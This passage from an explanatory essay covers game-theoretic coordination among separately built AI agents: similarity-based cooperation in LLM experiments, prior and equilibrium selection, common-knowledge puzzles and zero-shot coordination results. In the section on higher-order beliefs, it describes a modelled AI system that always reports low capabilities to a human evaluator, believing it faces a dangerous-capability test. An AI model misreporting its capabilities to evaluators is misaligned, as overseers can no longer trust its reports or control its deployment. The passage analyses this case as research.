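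*Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* sets out a further objection, that causal models usually treat a player's choice as an intervention from outside. If Ann's choice is such an intervention, nothing she and Bob have in common determines it, so it is no evidence about Bob's. The dispute is therefore partly about whether Ann, while still deciding, should see her decision as an effect of earlier causes.

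An observer may be unable to tell which kind of reasoning an agent uses. Meulemans and colleagues show that when agents don't know how their environment works, an ordinary Bayesian agent can also learn to cooperate with its twin. It comes to believe, falsely, that its environment copies its moves, and nothing that happens contradicts this belief.

### What language models do with information about similarity

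The contributions Meulemans and colleagues list are definitions and proofs about ideal agents, not training results. They think the theory is relevant to current AI models because such models also predict their own actions along with what they will observe. The mixed-pool experiment in the previous section does not test this, because cooperation there seems to have come from mutual pressure.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on a single-round prisoner's dilemma. They gave each model a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, and collected ten decisions at each level. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

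Six of the models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score and tended to reason, as Lewis did, that the other agent's decision was separate from its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

The results partly fit a theory that Kundu and colleagues propose, in which the score is the probability that the other agent would make the same change of strategy. The theory predicts that, with their original payoffs, cooperation should begin at a score of 50%. When they increased the benefit of cooperation enough to lower the predicted threshold to 20% or less, three of the models almost always cooperated once the score reached 10% to 30%.

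However, these models received their similarity score in the prompt, whereas an embedded Bayesian agent would have to infer it from behaviour. Kundu and colleagues mention another 2026 study, in which Meulemans and others had language models infer similarity from past interactions. Some models also responded to uninformative scores. When the researchers said that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

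Kundu and colleagues also calculated actual scores for pairs of models in a game where mutual defection scores 1 point and mutual cooperation scores 2. When they measured similarity by how often the models agreed on a difficult exam, the models almost always defected and averaged 1.02 points. When each model instead judged its similarity to the other by reading the other's answers and reasoning on the same exam, the average rose to 1.62. The models were equally alike in both cases, but in the second they rated themselves as more similar than their answers suggested.

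## When separately built agents hold different assumptions

In most of the models so far, the equilibrium the players reached depended on something fixed before play began, such as a prior or a pool of training partners. A sceptic can conclude that reasoning about types only moves the equilibrium selection problem into the choice of priors and conventions. A designer who builds every player can make those choices consistently, but designers working separately may not.

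### Two builders, two conventions

Take the simultaneous game that follows Bob's entry, and suppose that different companies build Ann's agent and Bob's. Each company picks one of the two conventions, with equal chance and without consulting the other:

| Conventions picked | Chance | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick Up/Left | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| Both pick Down/Right | 1/4 | 1 | 4 |
| They pick different ones | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

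Each agent's expected payoff is 4/4 + 1/4 = 1.25. If both companies instead choose the convention with one shared coin toss, each agent's expected payoff is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5.

Without a shared signal, no rule that treats the two sides alike can give each agent more than 1.25 on average in a single round. If each agent insists on its favourite convention with probability r, each agent's expected payoff is 5r(1 − r), which is highest at r = 1/2. But the companies would not keep r at 1/2, because if one picks at random, the other does better by insisting on its own favourite. If both companies insist, or both pick the other side's favourite, both agents always get 0.

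Repeating the game can make coordination failures worse. Suppose both companies want a fair outcome and teach their agents to take turns, but Ann's agent expects to start with Up/Left and Bob's with Down/Right. They play Up against Right, then Down against Left, and get 0 in every round. Each convention may also include a punishment, such as insisting on one's own favourite for ten rounds after the other agent departs from the pattern. Each agent then sees the other's first move as a deviation, so Ann's insists on Up and Bob's insists on Right. If each also treats the other's punishment as a new deviation, the punishments never end.

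Ann's agent could break the cycle by considering that Bob's follows a different convention, unless its list of types omits that possibility or its own convention rules it out, as "lady's choice" did. Recognising the clash is not enough, because if both agents switch at the same moment, they mismatch again. If each switched with probability 1/2 after every mismatch, they would take two rounds on average to match. But an agent that never switched would always end up with its favourite outcome against an agent that switched this way, so each company has a reason to build one that never switches.

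### Clifton's two selection problems

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, treats the deployment of AI systems as a game between principals, the people or organisations the systems act for. Each principal chooses an agent, and this game too has many equilibria. Two teams might each train a population of agents to treat each other fairly, yet agents from the two populations could do disastrously when they meet. A developer therefore cannot establish that an agent is safe by testing it only with agents from its own population.

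The principals may also disagree about what is fair. In Clifton's example, two players each want the other to give way, and one has more to gain. Taking turns gives them average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5. Equal payoffs would require twelve rounds of one outcome for every seven of the other. The second player might demand still more, because it can hurt the first more than the first can hurt it. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) studies such bargaining problems and reports better results from "norm-adaptive" policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. These policies still need a norm that both sides will accept.

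Clifton's second problem concerns players' beliefs about one another's types. Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the usual solution concept when players have private information, assumes that these beliefs come from a shared prior. Suppose a Threatener demands resources from a Target. The Target loses 2 if it gives in and 10 if the Threatener carries out the threat. The Threatener may be able to commit to the threat, or it may be bluffing. The Target gives in if it thinks the chance that the Threatener is committed is above 20%. A Threatener that can commit does so only if it expects the Target to give in.

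| Target's probability of commitment | What the Threatener thinks it is | Result with a Threatener that can commit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | The Target gives in |
| 10% | 10% | No threat |
| 30% | 10% | No threat |
| 10% | 30% | The Threatener carries out the threat |

The last result is the worst for both agents, and a common prior would prevent it. It can happen even if both agents are rational. Clifton points out that there may be many reasonable priors about another agent's private information, which is hard to learn from observation.

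The principals could avoid both problems by building a single agent or by agreeing on the design of every agent. More modestly, they could agree only on a procedure for high-stakes encounters. Averaging the agents' reported probabilities would not work well, because the Target would gain by understating its own. Clifton suggests agreeing in advance on a measure of how well a probability fits the evidence both sides have seen, and having both agents use whichever probability fits best.

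A commenter on *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* objected that the problem is just not knowing who your partner is, and that describing it in terms of priors and equilibria adds little. A reply noted that principals can, in theory, arrange for their agents to know the relevant facts about each other. That would prevent the threat from being carried out, but it would not settle whose convention to follow. If Ann's company learned that Bob's agent always plays Right, its best response would be Down, so whichever company committed first would benefit.

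### Different beliefs about which game it is

Two agents may disagree about the rules and payoffs. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, model this with influence diagrams, graphs that show what each agent decides, observes and values. Each agent can have its own diagram of the game and its own beliefs about the others' diagrams, and the agents need not share a common prior.

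In their example, a human checks whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly. The system's capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise, and the human can see which. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for deploying nothing. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. But the system wrongly thinks this is a test for dangerous capabilities, in which the human sees only its report and wants to deploy only weak systems. It therefore always reports low capabilities, and the human rejects it whenever its capabilities are high. The human's expected payoff is 0.9 and the system's is 0.8, whereas honest reports would give each of them 1.

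A common prior that matched the system's beliefs would give the true game probability zero, and Bayes' rule could then never make the human certain of that game. Finite models of this kind still have Nash equilibria, but they can be strange. In one equilibrium, the system expects the human to act at random in the game it believes they are playing, even though it also believes the human is certain of that game and would do better by always deploying.

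Foxabbott and colleagues replace Nash equilibrium with a calculation that works up from the bottom of a finite hierarchy of beliefs:

1. The system thinks that the human expects honest reports. In the game it has in mind, the human would then deploy it after a low report.
2. The system's best response is always to report low capabilities.
3. The human, who knows what the system believes, expects this and deploys it only when the report is true.

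This gives the intuitive answer, but it depends on the assumption in the first step. If the system thought the human expected every report to be the opposite of the truth, it would always report high capabilities, and the human would reject it 90% of the time. The modeller has to choose the starting assumption, just as a Bayesian has to choose a prior.

### How far the reasoning goes

The number of levels can also change what players should do. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives the standard example. In a simplified version, Lizzi and Joanna each choose A or B. A player who chooses A always gets 0. If conditions are good, each player gets 2 when both choose B, but a player who chooses B alone loses 3. If conditions are bad, anyone who chooses B loses 3.

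In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, two players, Lizzi and Joanna, face conditions that are bad with probability 0.51 and otherwise good. Only Lizzi learns which. If conditions are good, her computer emails Joanna's, which automatically confirms, then Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a small chance ε of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each player sees only how many emails her own computer sent.

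1. If Lizzi's computer sent none, conditions are bad, so she chooses A.
2. If Joanna's sent none, either conditions are bad (probability 0.51) or the first email got lost (0.49ε). The first is more likely, so she chooses A.
3. If Lizzi's sent one, either that email got lost (probability ε) or Joanna's confirmation did ((1 − ε)ε). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Joanna chooses A. B would therefore cost Lizzi 3 more than half the time and earn her 2 less than half the time, so she chooses A.
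4. The same argument applies after every further email.

Neither player ever chooses B, even after a hundred confirmations. If good conditions were common knowledge, so that both knew it, both knew that both knew it, and so on, they could each get 2. *Faulty Communication* finds that the players' failure to choose B also holds with more realistic timing of messages and in some larger groups.

Whether messages let players coordinate depends on who sends them to whom. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* introduces a mediator who informs both players in the same way, which can let them coordinate when even a hundred confirmations between them would not. Suppose the mediator emails each player whenever conditions are good, and each email gets lost independently with probability ε. If both choose B only after receiving an email, a player who receives one expects 2(1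 − ε) − 3ε from B, which is better than A as long as ε is below 40%.

The argument for A also requires players to follow every step. *All Types Naive and Canny* (Heifetz and Kets, 2012) cites a result by Tomasz Strzalecki that the email game can have several equilibria when players reason only to a finite depth.

Even a suspicion of limited reasoning can have a similar effect. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) showed that, when payoffs are sufficiently uncertain, almost every type has only one rationalizable action if players reason without limit and commonly believe that they all do. In *Robust Multiplicity with a Grain of Naiveté*, Heifetz and Kets (2013) proved that with only almost common belief, players can have several rationalizable actions even if they reason without limit and are nearly certain that everyone else does.

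In the simplest example, two players can each invest or not. Investing pays s if the other player also invests and s − 1 if not, while staying out pays 0. One player thinks s is equally likely to be 2 or −1, and has no view of what the other player believes. She expects 0.5 from investing if the other invests and −0.5 if not, so either choice is reasonable. Someone with the same beliefs about s who thinks he faces her cannot predict her choice, so either choice is reasonable for him too, and the same reasoning applies at each higher level of beliefs. Two companies that are slightly unsure how far each other's agents reason can therefore face a selection problem that would be resolved in theory if reasoning were unlimited.

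### Beliefs that no model can contain

Some of the strongest results about forward induction depend on a complete type structure, one that includes every possible belief. Brandenburger and Keisler's *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* shows that completeness has a logical limit. They use "assume" for a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all the player's other beliefs, and consider the sentence "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong."

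Suppose Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Then what she thinks Bob assumes is true, so she should think his assumption is right. If she does not believe it is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes is false, so she should think it is wrong. The sentence can't be true, so no model can include that combination of beliefs.

Their theorem covers any two-player model in which the players can describe each other's beliefs in first-order logic, the standard language of "all", "some", "and" and "not". In every such model, at least one statement about a player is possible, but the other player can never assume it. Complete models, which have no such gaps, exist for weaker languages, such as one without "not". The forward induction theorems still hold because their technical conditions in effect restrict the language. The gaps can occur at statements about what one player believes about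 the other's beliefs, so they probably matter much less to two AI agents than a difference in priors does.

### Agreements and obvious choices

A shared coin toss is self-enforcing because whichever convention it selects is an equilibrium. The companies would still have to agree which side of the coin means Up/Left, but each expects 2.5 either way, so their conflict of interest is gone and only a pure coordination problem remains.

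Communication or a focal point can solve that kind of problem. Copies of one model seem to find focal points easily. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies that could not communicate picked the same option and received payoffs of 3 and 2, while the mixed equilibrium would have given each 1.2. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) had identical agents exchange their rankings of goals and then decide separately who should get a disputed goal. Five of the seven models agreed with their copies on the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts.

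Different models may find different things obvious, a risk that *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) raises for people working with AI systems. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues found an example in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026). Alice sees a cat or a dog and can signal to Bob by turning a light on or leaving it off. If Bob guesses the animal, a right answer gains the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can also pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees the pair a net gain of 5.

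Signalling is worth more than 5 only if Bob has a more than 75% chance of reading the light correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, took "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, interpreted it as naturally meaning dog. GPT-5.2 played worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. As Alice, it had removed the wall about 75% of the time, but after being told this it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw.

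Hayler and colleagues then gave the agents a short text telling them to reject plans that rely on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed. Developers could agree on this text without discussing any particular game. With it, the agents consistently removed the wall. In other games, however, it made them too cautious, and they kept choosing a safe option when they could have formed a convention as they played. In the running game, the same advice would favour Out, which gives each player 2. That is more than the 1.25 from entering with randomly chosen conventions but less than the 2.5 from a shared coin toss.

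### Training agents to work with strangers

Researchers use the term zero-shot coordination for the ability of agents to cooperate with partners they have not trained with. Much of the work uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints. Agents that train only with copies of themselves develop private codes for these hints, so they fail to coordinate with partners from other training runs.

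Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced two influential remedies. Other-play (2020) trains an agent as if its partner might have swapped any labels that the rules treat as interchangeable. In the cat-and-dog game, a signal would then be right half the time and worth 0 on average, so the agent learns to remove the wall. Off-belief learning (2021) goes further because, as *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) explains, agents at its first level interpret past actions only by their literal content, and agents at later levels interpret more. At the first level, a hint is evidence about the cards but not about the partner's intentions, much as Ann learns nothing about Bob's next move from a slip. *The Convention Gap* (2026) notes that other-play agents scored higher with human partners than self-play agents did.

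Other-play requires the designer to know which labels are interchangeable, and off-belief learning needs access to a simulator and a lot of computation. Neither method produces agents that form new conventions with a partner during play.

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, found that recent language models can do much of this without a special training method. They asked each model to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. The model had up to two hours to revise its program, but could test it only against partners it had written itself. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, where partners must form a convention as they play, pairs of agents from separate other-play runs averaged −3, while pairs of programs that Claude Fable 5.1 had written separately averaged 172. Programs by models from different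 companies also worked well together.

The Hanabi results separate two kinds of stranger, an independent run of the same method and a bot that follows conventions used by human players:

| Agent | With itself | With another run | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program | 20.6 | 19.5 | 14.9 |
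| The same, given the conventions in writing | 21.8 | 20.8 | 20.3 |
| Self-play guided by a GPT-6 Astra program that follows the conventions | 24.3 | 24.1 | 22.0 |

Off-belief learning made agents from separate runs almost perfectly compatible with one another but hardly helped them play with the bot. A written description of the bot's conventions helped a great deal, which supports the case for agreeing on conventions in advance.

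Hayler and colleagues reported poor coordination from model-written programs, but they used older models and allowed only one attempt. Chirra and colleagues also found that weaker models did worse. Shared training data may explain part of the stronger models' success, though GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the Overcooked V2 layouts on which its programs beat the earlier methods.

A more important limit is that partners in all these games share a single score, so neither has a reason to hold out for the convention it prefers, whereas each company does after Bob's entry. Training of this kind could help the companies' agents read a shared coin toss in the same way, but the companies would first have to agree to use a coin toss.
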